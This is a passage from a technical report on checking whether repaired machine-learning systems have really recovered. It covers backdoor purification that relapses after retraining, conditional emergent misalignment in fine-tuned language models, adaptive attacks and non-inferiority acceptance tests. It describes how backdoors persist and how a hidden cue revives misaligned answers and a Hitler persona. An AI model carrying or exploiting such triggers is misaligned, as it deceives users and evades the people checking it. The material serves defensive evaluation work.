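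The postal company's supplier manipulated 500 of 50,000 photographs, or 1 per cent. A consultant who recommends fine-tuning because it repaired a model with 10 per cent of its training data poisoned hasn't shown that it works at 1 per cent.

The same repair can have different results in different models. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues planted the same type of backdoor in two models that answer questions about images, then fine-tuned both on clean data. In LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate stayed at 98 per cent. In Qwen3-VL, it dropped to 0.2 per cent, but the score on ordinary questions fell from 84 to 9.

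### Post-purification robustness

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), who include much of the same team, asked whether repairs that seemed to work had removed the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* defines post-purification robustness as a repaired model's ability to withstand attempts to bring the backdoor back. To measure it, they trained each repaired model a little further on 1,000 images, at most ten of which carried the trigger, and then tested the attack again.

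The researchers tested five defences. ANP prunes suspicious units from the network. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST are forms of fine-tuning, and FST is the team's own method from 2023. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. They compared the results with two groups of models: those that had never learned the backdoor, and those repaired with "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with correct labels. The table gives averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10 models with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. The last row shows PAM, a new defence.

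| Model | Attack success before further training | Attack success after it |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| Exact purification | 1.3 per cent | 2.2 per cent |
| ANP | 1.5 per cent | 83.9 per cent |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 per cent | 87.3 per cent |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 per cent | 92.1 per cent |
| FST | 0.7 per cent | 93.9 per cent |
| I-BAU | 2.9 per cent | 98.3 per cent |
| PAM | 2.2 per cent | 4.6 per cent |

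Before the extra training, FST was within a tenth of a point of the clean models, but afterwards the gap was 91 points. Clean accuracy would not have revealed the relapse, because it stayed at about 94 per cent for FST throughout.

The result has to be compared with the row for models that had never learned the backdoor, because any model learns a backdoor from enough triggered images. Min and colleagues kept the number small because just ten images of the simplest trigger would have considerably raised attack success even in a clean model. An operator who runs this test without a clean model for comparison can't tell a revived fault from a new one.

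The postal company could plausibly meet these conditions. Its first search left 100 manipulated photographs among the remaining 49,600, so an update that reuses 1,000 old photographs at random would include about two manipulated ones. Min and colleagues used between one and ten.

Keeping the weights fixed does not remove the risk entirely. Min and colleagues also altered the triggered images so that the repaired model responded as if it had received the extra training, which raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average. To work out the alterations, they needed a retrained copy of the repaired model, which most outsiders wouldn't have. They also tested alterations computed for one defence on models repaired with other defences, which is a fairer guide to what an outsider could do. Average attack success in that test was 32 per cent, still far too high for a classifier that hostile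 senders can probe.

To explain the relapses, Min and colleagues blended the weights of the poisoned model, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The blend is the repaired model at t = 1 and the poisoned model at t = 0. With the ordinary repairs, attack success rose above 20 per cent once the poisoned model's share passed half, whereas with exact purification it stayed low until that share passed 80 per cent. The ordinary repairs had apparently changed the model only enough to remove the bad behaviour, so a little training could bring it back. PAM counters this by calculating each correction at a point partway back towards the poisoned model, which pushes the repaired model further away from it.

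### Newer tests of the same repairs

PAM did much worse when another team tested it on more attacks. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repaired CIFAR-10 models after ten kinds of backdoor attack and then trained them briefly on data containing a few poisoned samples. This retraining raised the average attack success rate from 13 to 45 per cent for PAM, from 17 to 51 per cent for ANP, and from 11 to 78 per cent for SAU, a defence that Min and colleagues had not tested.

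Zhu and colleagues trace PAM's weakness to its use of triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, which works poorly against attacks whose triggers resemble ordinary features of the target class. That cannot fully explain the weakness, because PAM also relapsed to 58 per cent on BadNets, a simple patch trigger on which Min and colleagues had measured 4 per cent. The two teams may have used different amounts of poison or further training. A relapse rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of further training.

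The paper's own defence, BI-BAU, creates altered images that push the model in the direction the backdoor had changed it, and trains the model to label them correctly. Its better version went from 4 to 12 per cent on average, close to the 10 per cent for a repair that used the real trigger. It also lowered clean accuracy from 90 to 84 per cent, a loss that an operator might reasonably refuse to accept.

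One attack, Refool, returned to a 71 per cent success rate even after the repair that used the real trigger. That repair may have left part of the fault in place, or models may learn Refool's trigger, which imitates reflections, so easily that a few images are enough to teach it. Training a clean model on the same images would show which explanation is right.

All these tests infer the cause from behaviour. Yang and colleagues examined the weights themselves. They compared the changes that poisoned fine-tuning made to a model with those made by clean fine-tuning, and found that most of the changes pointed in the same directions. A few were nearly at right angles to anything in the clean model, and removing those brought attack success to zero. If D holds these directions in a layer, ΔW is the layer's change before the repair and ΔW′ the change after it, the share of the suspicious change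 that survives is

r = Σ‖ΔW′ᵀD‖² / Σ‖ΔWᵀD‖²

summed over layers. Four existing repairs left r at 0.93 or more. One of them, a pruning method, had cut attack success to 0.6 per cent for one attack on LLaVA-1.5, so a low score on the test went with an almost untouched cause. The new method, OrthoPurify, left r at 0.17 or less.

The comparison favours OrthoPurify because it works by deleting those directions. The directions also don't contain the whole backdoor, since a model that kept only them rarely carried out the attack. A low r is supporting evidence, but the operator still needs to test whether the behaviour returns.

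Removing a substitute fault is a poor test of whether the original is gone. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of the search components that AI agents use, adapted a defence that plants a second, harmless backdoor and then removes it, in the hope of removing the original too. The second backdoor's target ranked first in every training case after planting and in none after removal, but the original backdoor persisted. A team that checked only the backdoor it had planted would have reported complete success. The defence was designed for image classifiers, so a version built for search might do better.

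### Faults that appear only in certain contexts

Backdoor research starts with a known trigger, but a fault in a language model can depend on a context that nobody chose. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without warning the user also made it give dangerous advice, lie about facts and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

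*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) examined three ways to prevent or repair misalignment. Dilution mixes the bad training examples with harmless ones. Later fine-tuning trains the damaged model on helpful, harmless and honest conversations. Inoculation prompting pairs the bad training examples with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it plausible, so that the model will not behave that way once the instruction is gone.

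In the main test, GPT-4o judged 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The researchers then repeated the test with cues that resembled the training data. After training on insecure code, for example, the cue was an instruction to format every answer as a Python string.

| Repair and training data | Bad answers without the cue | Bad answers with the cue |
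|---|---|---|
| Dilution: 20 per cent insecure code (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4 per cent | 22.3 per cent |
| Dilution: 90 per cent insecure code (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4 per cent | 25.0 per cent |
| Dilution: 20 per cent poisonous fish recipes (GPT-4o) | 0 | 1.4 to 8.7 per cent on three questions about the sea or seafood |
| Later fine-tuning: 10,000 good conversations after insecure code (GPT-4o) | Close to 0 | 0.41 per cent |
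| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Close to 0 | 7.1 per cent |
| Inoculation: false trivia answers written by the model itself (GPT-4.1) | 0 with similar or opposite instructions | 11.6 per cent with the exact instruction |

The cue that triggers a hidden fault can be an ordinary topic. A version of GPT-4o was trained on data in which recipes contained a poisonous ingredient if, and only if, they were for fish. The model answered normally every time when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but gave bad answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the question was about a fishing trip. It scored as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have caught the fault.

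The evidence that a fault remains is weakest for later fine-tuning. A rate of 0.41 per cent is about three answers in 800, and they came from only two of the eight questions. The original model gave no such answers, so the fault probably does remain, but for many uses an operator could call this repair a success. GPT-4o also showed very little of the effect with the teaching data, at 0.3 per cent. Dilution left far more of the fault, and its effect was hard to predict. On some questions, models trained with more insecure code gave fewer bad answers when the cue was present.

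Inoculation can hide a fault that certain prompts bring back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, among 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time. They then trained ten models on the same data with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave his name in at most 1 per cent of answers when prompted without the instruction, but almost every time when it was included. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many answers. A request to be funny while roleplaying had no effect on some models but produced rates of up to 90 per cent in others. With a different inoculation instruction, the persona returned only when the prompt's wording was very close to that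 used in training.

Control models help to rule out the cues alone as the cause of the bad answers. Models trained on secure code gave almost no bad answers with the teaching cue, and harmless instructions that led the inoculated models to give bad answers did not have that effect on the original GPT-4.1.

These experiments used small fine-tuning runs, which Dubiński and colleagues call a toy setting. Commercial developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and learns from those that score well. Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in such training. Dubiński and colleagues found two possible reasons for this, though neither change eliminated the fault in their tests. Using answers that the model had written itself, instead of another model's, lowered the rate with the exact instruction from 21.6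 to 11.6 per cent in GPT-4.1. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered the same rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent in DeepSeek-V3.1.

Dilution and inoculation reduced bad behaviour overall, so an operator may still want to use them, but should not accept the model based on general questions alone. After a poisoning, the operator usually has some of the bad data and can build test contexts from its topics, formats and wording. If the repair used an inoculation instruction, the tests should include that instruction, its opposite and loosely similar ones. The operator should also test an agent on tasks it carries out. In the Anthropic work, safety training on conversations removed misalignment from conversational tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests of agents.

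### Attacks adapted to the repaired system

When an attacker manipulates inputs instead of training data, the obvious test is to run the original attack again. This is weak because an adversarial example is made for a particular model. In the notation of Dai and colleagues, T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to an input x, and the ideal attack on a model M is

P(x, y, M) = the x′ in T(x) that maximises ℓ(M(x′), y)

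where y is the right answer and ℓ measures the model's error. M is part of the formula, so when the repair changes the model from M₀ to M₁, the worst input changes too. Replaying the old attack measures the error of M₁ on P(x, y, M₀). An attacker who keeps working will look for P(x, y, M₁).

Suppose the postal company saved 200 photographs that senders had altered to fool its classifier, and added them to the training data with correct labels. The repaired model classifies 194 of them correctly, so the replayed attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time. Testers then search for new alterations of the same 200 photographs, within the same limits but against the repaired model, and succeed with 82. That is an attack success rate of 41 per cent, so the model has mostly memorised the examples it was shown.

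Even that figure may be too low, because finding the ideal attack is usually infeasible. Testers use a search that approximates it, and a better search might succeed more often. Dai and colleagues also allow for an attacker who knows how the defence works. Testers should have the same knowledge, because a defence that relies on a secret design can fail once somebody works it out.

Yang and colleagues tested their backdoor repair method, OrthoPurify, against a simulated attacker who knows that it looks for unusual directions in the weights and so penalises such directions while planting the backdoor. OrthoPurify removed the backdoor when the penalty was weak, and when it was strong the backdoor hardly worked even before repair. However, they had tightened the method's threshold from 50 to 20 degrees for this test, so the result supports the stricter setting but doesn't show how well the standard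 one would work.

The repaired model must also withstand the attacks it resisted before, as Dai and colleagues' definition of resilience requires. Training against one kind of manipulation can weaken the defence against another. If the company's old model let through 6 per cent of parcels with distorted images and the repaired one lets through 19 per cent, the repair has replaced one weakness with another, and a test limited to the latest attack would not detect the new one.

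### When to stop looking

A sceptic can object that no finite set of tests can show that the fault is gone, because every test covers only some triggers, contexts and attacks, and a residual fault may lie outside them. Dubiński and colleagues concede much of this. They write that someone who doesn't know the bad training data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that trying every possible trigger may not be practical. PAM's results also support the objection, since it looked nearly as good as a clean model after four attacks but failed after ten.

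The objection is right about the unlimited claim, but an operator seldom needs to make that claim. A narrower one names the threat, the effort the testers spent and the contexts they covered. For attacks on inputs, it gives the type of change and its maximum size, since a model that resists small changes may fail against larger ones. For backdoors, the company might write:

- with a coloured sticker of up to 5 cm anywhere on the parcel, at most 5 per cent of batteries go through as ordinary goods
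- after further training on 1,000 photographs, ten of them stickered and mislabelled, the rate is at most 3 points above that of a clean model given the same training
- the claim lapses if the company changes the camera, trains on more than 1,000 further photographs or uses the model for other goods

Testers can check each of these statements, and new evidence can refute them. The number of parcels they need depends on how rare the failures are. But the company chooses the limits, and an attacker has no reason to stay within them. A claim about stickers gives little assurance if senders can just as easily use coloured tape. The company should therefore base the limits on what senders can do and how it will use the model. If the testers' budget is too small to cover everything within those limits, the company should restrict how it uses the model.

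Rebuilding the system from trusted data avoids much of the search for a hidden fault. A model that never learned from the manipulated photographs can't retain anything from them, so people need to investigate whether the data are clean, which they can at least do photograph by photograph. The rebuild has to exclude every doubtful photograph, because Goel and colleagues found that a fifth of the poisoned data can be enough to plant the backdoor again.

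Sometimes only part of the system needs rebuilding. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, developers usually fine-tune a small adapter that connects an image component to a language model, and leave both components unchanged. The developer can compare the unchanged parts with the published weights and retrain the adapter, which was trained on only 3,000 examples in the experiments. This fails if the published weights were already poisoned, and one attack that Yang and colleagues tested plants its backdoor in the image component.

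Many operators can't rebuild their model. Nguyen and colleagues mention companies that bought a finished model or can't use the original training data because of retention or privacy rules, and Zhu and colleagues assume the defender has too little clean data to train a new model. These operators have to rely on the limited claim. Operators who can rebuild still need that claim for manipulated inputs, because even a classifier trained only on clean photographs can have adversarial examples.

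## Setting the pass mark and testing against it

After a repair, testers can support only limited claims, each containing a number, such as that the system lets through at most 5 per cent of stickered batteries as ordinary goods. The company has to decide how to set that number and how strong the evidence must be that the system meets it.

### Three kinds of pass mark

A pass mark can be a fixed minimum, a fraction of the baseline or a maximum drop from it. For batteries in opaque bags, the company might require 90 per cent recognition, 95 per cent of a reference model's score, or a score at most 2 points below the reference. How much these marks differ depends on the reference model's score.

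| Reference model recognises | Fixed minimum | 95 per cent of the reference | At most 2 points below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 94.05 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 90 per cent | 90.25 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 90 per cent | 76 per cent | 78 per cent |

The fraction is lax when the reference is good, like the threshold Goel and colleagues proposed. In the first row it allows almost 6 missed batteries in 100, while the maximum loss allows 3. If the bags are so opaque that the reference reaches only 80 per cent, the reference itself fails the fixed minimum, but the fraction and the maximum loss would accept a model that misses more than 20 batteries in 100.

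A fixed minimum follows from what the system is for. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, give the example of a handwriting classifier that sorts post. Once it gets more than 5 per cent of items wrong, the mistakes cost more than the staff time it saves. Nobody would use it below that level, so McCoppin and colleagues count performance there as zero:

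f(δ) = a(δ) if a(δ) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Here a(δ) is the model's accuracy when someone alters its inputs by an amount δ, and τ is the minimum acceptable accuracy. Suppose a parcel company needs its sorting model to be 95 per cent accurate, and senders alter photographs slightly, moderately or heavily, each equally often. Model A scores 98, 96 and 40 per cent respectively, and model B scores 94, 93 and 90. B has the higher plain average, 92 against 78, but the company can't use it because it falls below the minimum in all three conditions. If scores below the minimum count as zero, A averages 65 and B averages zero.

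McCoppin and colleagues suggest default minimums for operators who have no cost figures. Each default is a fixed statistical distance above guessing. With ten classes it is 25 per cent accuracy, which means the company's sorter would misroute three parcels in four. Passing at this level shows only that a model beats chance, so they advise using costs and benefits to set the actual pass mark.

After an attack on inputs, a fixed limit on the attack success rate makes most sense, because returning to the earlier rate would leave the system exposed. A limit on how far performance may drop suits ordinary inputs, because the concern there is that the repair has done damage.

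After poisoning, the company can set both a maximum performance drop from the clean retrain on ordinary inputs and a fixed limit on the attack's success rate in the affected domain. Fractions are more useful to researchers who rank repair methods across datasets with different baselines, as Goel and colleagues did, than to an operator who has to accept or reject one model.

After distribution shift, the company can judge whether a repair has achieved what it could by limiting how far the repaired model may score below a reference model trained partly on new data. It also needs a fixed minimum score to decide whether any model should do the job. If even the reference model scores below that minimum, more training of the same kind is unlikely to help, and staff may have to open the bags.

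### Why "no significant difference" does not show recovery

Teams often claim recovery because they found no statistically significant difference between the repaired model and the reference. Suppose the company tests each model on a separate set of 50 photographs. The reference gets 47 right (94 per cent) and the repaired model 42 (84 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 2. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but 50 photographs per model are too few to tell whether the model has recovered, and it could easily be 10 or 20 points worse than the reference.

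This rule gives a team a reason to test as little as possible. With a million photographs for each model, even a fall from 94.0 to 93.9 per cent would be statistically significant, so a good repair would fail.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. Before seeing any results, the tester sets a non-inferiority margin Δ, the largest loss against the baseline that the company will tolerate, and then assumes that the repaired model loses at least that much:

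H₀: p(repaired) − p(reference) ≤ −Δ

The model passes only if the data rule this assumption out, which happens when the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference is above −Δ. With a margin of 1 point, the repaired model fails the test on 50 photographs, where the lower end is −22, and passes the test on a million, where it is −0.17. Failing doesn't prove that the loss exceeds the margin, since a larger test might still show that the loss is smaller.

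### A worked specification

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The company uses a second classifier, at its customs depot, to decide how staff handle each box. A supplier planted a backdoor that made the model classify any box with a printed star on its label as "documents", which skip inspection. Engineers have repaired the model, and the supplier has since handed over the full list of manipulated images, so the company can also train clean models.

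| Part | What the company wrote before testing |
|---|---|
| System and event | The depot's classifier after the star-label poisoning |
| Affected domain | Boxes with the printed star |
| Baseline | A clean retrain |
| Comparison group | Five clean retrains, shown the same starred boxes |
| Ordinary accuracy | On 10,000 unaffected images, the lower end of the two-sided 95 per cent interval for the difference from the baseline must be above −1 point |
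| Attack success | On 300 starred boxes, the upper 95 per cent bound on the share filed as documents must be below 1 per cent |
| Groups | For hand-wrapped and machine-packed boxes separately, the lower end of the same kind of interval must be above −3 points |
| Time window | Within 14 days of the repair, and again after the first routine update |
| Verdict | The model passes only if it meets every condition |

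The margin is 1 point because the depot handles 20,000 boxes a day and its staff can correct about 200 more errors a day than they do now.

The clean retrain classifies 94.0 per cent of the unaffected images correctly and the repaired model 93.6 per cent, a loss of 0.4 points. If the company had tested the two models on separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be

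√(0.940 × 0.060 / 10,000 + 0.936 × 0.064 / 10,000) = 0.0034, or 0.34 points

The verdict would then depend on which confidence bound the company had chosen. A one-sided 95 per cent bound is −0.4 − 1.645 × 0.34 = −0.96, which passes. The lower end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval is −0.4 − 1.96 × 0.34 = −1.07, which fails. A model that is exactly 1 point worse would pass 5 per cent of the time with the one-sided bound and 2.5 per cent of the time with the two-sided interval. Either can be reasonable, but the choice has to be in the specification.

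In fact both models classified the same 10,000 images, so the company should compare them image by image. The repaired model got 210 images wrong that the retrain had got right (losses), and 170 right that the retrain had got wrong (gains). On the other 9,620 images, both were right or both were wrong. With b losses, c gains and n images, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(380 − 0.16) / 10,000 = 0.00195, or 0.195 points

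| Analysis | Standard error | Lower bound | Verdict at a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, one-sided 95 per cent | 0.34 points | −0.96 points | Pass |
| Independent samples, two-sided 95 per cent | 0.34 points | −1.07 points | Fail |
| Same images, two-sided 95 per cent | 0.195 points | −0.78 points | Pass |

The paired error is smaller because both models tend to fail on the same hard images, and comparing them on each image removes that shared variation. The paired formula is the correct one here because both models were tested on the same images. It also makes a good repair far more likely to pass. If the true loss is 0.4 points, a repaired model would pass about 87 per cent of the time with the paired test, but only 42 per cent with separate samples and a two-sided interval.

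The full paired interval runs from −0.78 to −0.02. It excludes zero, so the repaired model is significantly worse than the retrain. It still passes because the loss is smaller than the company decided to tolerate. The interval reflects only chance in which images were selected, so the company would need its replicas to account for variation between retrains.

Like the usual test of the battery classifier, this condition says little about the backdoor, because none of the images shows the trigger.

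### Bounding rare failures

The repaired model filed none of the 300 starred boxes as documents. This doesn't show that the attack success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

With 300 attempts the bound is 0.99 per cent, just under the company's limit. With 3,000 it is about 0.1 per cent. If 20,000 starred boxes a year reach the depot, up to about 200 could still skip inspection under the first bound and up to about 20 under the second. Both bounds apply only to this trigger, the star, and to boxes like the ones tested.

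The attempts also have to be independent. Three hundred photographs of the same ten boxes contain much less information than photographs of 300 different boxes, because a model that handles one picture of a box correctly will probably handle other pictures of that box correctly.

A single success would have raised the bound to about 1.6 per cent. The company would then need 473 attempts in total, with no further success, to bring it below 1 per cent. It can't keep adding boxes until the bound is acceptable, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. If it wants to allow a second stage of testing, the specification has to include that stage and adjust the bound for it.

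A strict rule also rejects some good models. A model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the permitted rate, would produce at least one success in 300 attempts about a quarter of the time. A larger test that allowed a few successes would reject fewer such models.

Clean models must also be able to meet the limit. At the depot, none of the five clean retrains files a starred box as documents. A 1 per cent limit would not work for the battery classifier, because the clean models' rate was 1.6 per cent, so the company needs to limit the excess over that rate instead.

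### Every measure and every group

The depot's model has passed two conditions and has one left. The company divides the 10,000 unaffected images by type of packing:

| Boxes | Losses | Gains | Difference | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-wrapped (500 images) | 45 | 5 | −8.0 points | −10.7 to −5.3 |
| Machine-packed (9,500 images) | 165 | 165 | 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| All (10,000 images) | 210 | 170 | −0.4 points | −0.78 to −0.02 |

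The model fails the specification. The entire net loss comes from hand-wrapped boxes, which are probably from small sellers. These boxes make up only 5 per cent of the images, so an 8-point loss on them is a 0.4-point loss overall.

Each small group needs many test images of its own. If two models disagree on 5 per cent of images, with gains equal to losses, the company needs about 1,900 images of a group to show that the loss is under 1 point. With 500 images, it can only rule out losses greater than about 2 points. The company therefore used a 3-point margin for groups, though a seller of hand-wrapped boxes could fairly ask it to collect more images instead.

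Requiring a model to pass every test doesn't raise the chance of wrongly accepting it. A model that doesn't meet one of the conditions can be accepted only if it passes that condition's test by luck, so the chance of accepting it is no higher than that test's error rate. If the company instead accepted a model that passed any one of ten independent tests, each with an error rate of 2.5 per cent, it would have a 22 per cent chance of accepting a model that should fail all ten.

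Requiring a model to pass every test means that more good models fail. A sound repair that has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests passes all of them only 35 per cent of the time. The company should therefore leave out measures that duplicate each other and make the remaining tests large enough that a sound repair rarely fails by chance.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) requires an update to medical software to be better on at least one measure, as well as non-inferior on all of them. Without the requirement to improve, a manufacturer could release updates that bring no benefit and may be slightly worse. For a repair, the natural equivalent is to require that the repaired model clearly beat the damaged one in the affected domain.

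### Whether gains may pay for losses

Margins already allow a model to lose a little on one measure while it gains on another. People disagree about whether a large enough gain should excuse a loss beyond the margin.

Suppose another repair at the depot raises the share of prohibited goods that the model detects from 90 to 97 per cent, but also raises the share of harmless boxes sent to inspection by 1.2 percentage points. If the margin is 1 point, a rigid rule rejects the repair for exceeding it by 0.2 points. If 200 of the 20,000 boxes each day contain prohibited goods, the repair finds 14 more of them and causes about 238 needless inspections. Rejecting it is a mistake if one missed item is worse than 17 needless inspections, which seems likely for explosives.

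There are still good reasons for a rigid rule. How many needless inspections to accept for each explosive caught is a matter of judgement, and a team can change its answer to suit the results once it has seen them. The gains and losses may also fall on different people, as they do when sellers of hand-wrapped boxes are made worse off to improve service for everyone else. Under attack, averaging is wrong because it relies on inputs arriving in fixed proportions, while an attacker sends whatever the model handles worst.

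Accuracy gains are also worthless if the model stays below the minimum. McCoppin and colleagues tested image classifiers trained to resist alterations of different sizes. With a minimum of 70 per cent accuracy, training against large alterations gave a worse overall result than training against moderate ones, because it improved accuracy mainly where the model was below the minimum and lowered it where the model had been usable. Without the minimum, the same change would have counted as an improvement.

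The company can let gains on some measures make up for losses on others, within limits. It would set a minimum for each safety measure and each group, and no gain elsewhere could make up for falling below one. Before testing, it would also decide how large a gain must be to offset a given loss above those minimums. The explosives repair could then pass if the minimum for harmless boxes were set a little lower, but the model that fails on hand-wrapped boxes would still be rejected under any reasonable minimum for that group.

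### Small losses that add up

A repaired model usually changes again, and the company must decide what to compare each update with. Suppose it compares each version with the one before, using a 1-point margin, and each of five updates loses 0.8 points. Every update passes if the test is large enough, but accuracy falls by 4 points in all, from 94.0 to 90.0 per cent. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, when each new drug is slightly worse than the last and then becomes the standard for the next.

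Comparing every version with the original model would have stopped the second update, which is 1.6 points below the original. But a fixed baseline doesn't account for later improvements. If the original scored 70 per cent and later versions reached 80, an update that falls back to 70 still passes.

A model whose true loss is exactly the margin passes a single test by chance 2.5 per cent of the time. A developer who submits 20 such models, each tested on new data, has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

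Feng and colleagues simulated six approval policies for a classifier with two measures, sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with a margin of 5 points on each:

- Fixed keeps the first model
- Blind approves every update
- Baseline compares each update with the first model
- Reset compares it with the model now in use
- BAC (bad approval count) compares it with every model approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals
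- BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) does the same but relaxes the limit when the developer proves real improvements

BAC sets an error budget, which caps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of time. In the simulations, the budget was 0.2 for any window of 15 time points. Each proposed model uses part of the budget, and the developer gets that part back once the test has left the window. If a developer proposes a model at every time point and divides the budget evenly, each proposal is tested at an error rate of roughly 0.013, instead of the 0.05 that Baseline and Reset use. The comparisons run from the oldest approved model to the newest and stop at the first failure, so making several comparisons requires no extra budget.

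BABR gives the developer more budget for showing that a new model is better than the last "benchmark", an approved model that was itself shown to be better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues reward new benchmarks instead of approvals because a developer could keep getting approvals by switching between two similar models.

The table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity followed the same pattern.

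| Policy | Proposals steadily worsen: final model | Proposals improve and worsen in turn: final model | Proposals improve greatly: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 per cent | 69.7 per cent | 68.2 per cent |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1 per cent | 79.0 per cent |
| Baseline | 77.9 per cent | 74.9 per cent | 77.9 per cent |
| Reset | 71.5 per cent | 80.1 per cent | 77.1 per cent |
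| BAC | 77.8 per cent | 79.9 per cent | 75.3 per cent |
| BABR | 77.7 per cent | 79.9 per cent | 75.7 per cent |

In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated between proposals. Reset approved about nine of these updates and lost around 7 points on both measures. Baseline performed well in that simulation but badly in the second, where the first model was so weak that almost any later one seemed acceptable by comparison. BAC and BABR avoided both failures.

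BAC and BABR delay good updates. In the third simulation, all the policies that allowed updates ended with almost equally good models, but BAC and BABR took longer to approve them. Patients would have had a model with an average sensitivity of 75.3 or 75.7 per cent under these two policies, against 77.1 under Reset and 79.0 under Blind, which does no testing. (The paper's text mentions a 4 per cent gap between the final models under BABR and Reset, but its table gives 80.2 per cent for both.) When the developer retrained one model on growing data, average sensitivity was 82.5 per cent under BAC and BABR, 84.0 under Reset and 92.2 under Blind. Skipping the tests works best when every update is good, but a developer can't know that beforehand.

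The guarantees depend on stable conditions. Feng and colleagues also simulated proposals that were better than the model in use at certain times, as a seasonal model might be, but worse on average. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 per cent, while keeping the first model would have given 77.3 per cent. The researchers recommend checking that the ranking of models stays fairly constant before using either policy. The company can't assume this after a distribution shift, so it should test updates on data from more than one season or wait until conditions settle.

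Controlling errors indefinitely would also make approval very slow, because the error budget would never reset. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the whole system every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

### Criteria agreed with a regulator in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since built part of this into its rules for medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers normally need a new submission for a significant change to a device. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), they can instead describe future changes in the original submission, along with the methods for making and testing them and an assessment of their effects. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr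 (2025), a change that is outside the plan or cannot meet its acceptance criteria still needs one.

In the December 2024 edition of the guidance, FDA wants the plan to state the study design, performance measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests for each change. Developers should have no access to the test data, and a manufacturer that reuses the data should explain how it will avoid learning too much about them. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it has to record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again only if an analysis shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception needs strict records, because a manufacturer could otherwise keep attributing failures to outside causes and repeat the test until the change passes.

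In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable, so that it raises fewer false alarms. The plan requires the false-alarm rate to improve significantly and sensitivity to stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. FDA uses the placeholders y and z for the baseline and margin, but says that a real plan should give specific criteria whenever possible. Suppose, for illustration, that the original detects 92 per cent of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. A retrained version that detects 91.5 per cent, with an interval for the difference from −1.6 to 0.6 points, would pass if it also had significantly fewer false alarms. If the interval extended down to −2.3, the retrained version would fail however much the false-alarm rate improved.

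FDA also asks which high-risk groups the manufacturer will test and how it will make sure that better performance in one area doesn't come with an unacceptable decline in another. The manufacturer answers these questions, so the plan's strength depends on which answers FDA accepts.

To limit creep, FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. This combines Baseline and Reset, and it would stop the slide from 94 to 90 per cent at the second update. However, it can miss a decline from a later peak. If a device improves from 94 to 97 per cent and then loses 0.8 points in each of four updates, it ends at 93.8. Each version passes both comparisons at a 1-point margin, although the device ends 3.2 points below its best. Feng and colleagues' policies would catch this decline because they compare a new version with every approved one. A manufacturer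 can make the same comparisons under FDA's approach, since one question in the guidance covers previously validated versions in general.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

FDA designed these plans for foreseeable changes, which can include recovery from distribution shift. The guidance mentions observed drift as a possible trigger for retraining. A repair after poisoning fits only if the manufacturer described that specific kind of change beforehand and can follow the plan's methods. Retraining on newly collected data might qualify, but an unlearning method the manufacturer picked after discovering the attack would probably need a new submission.

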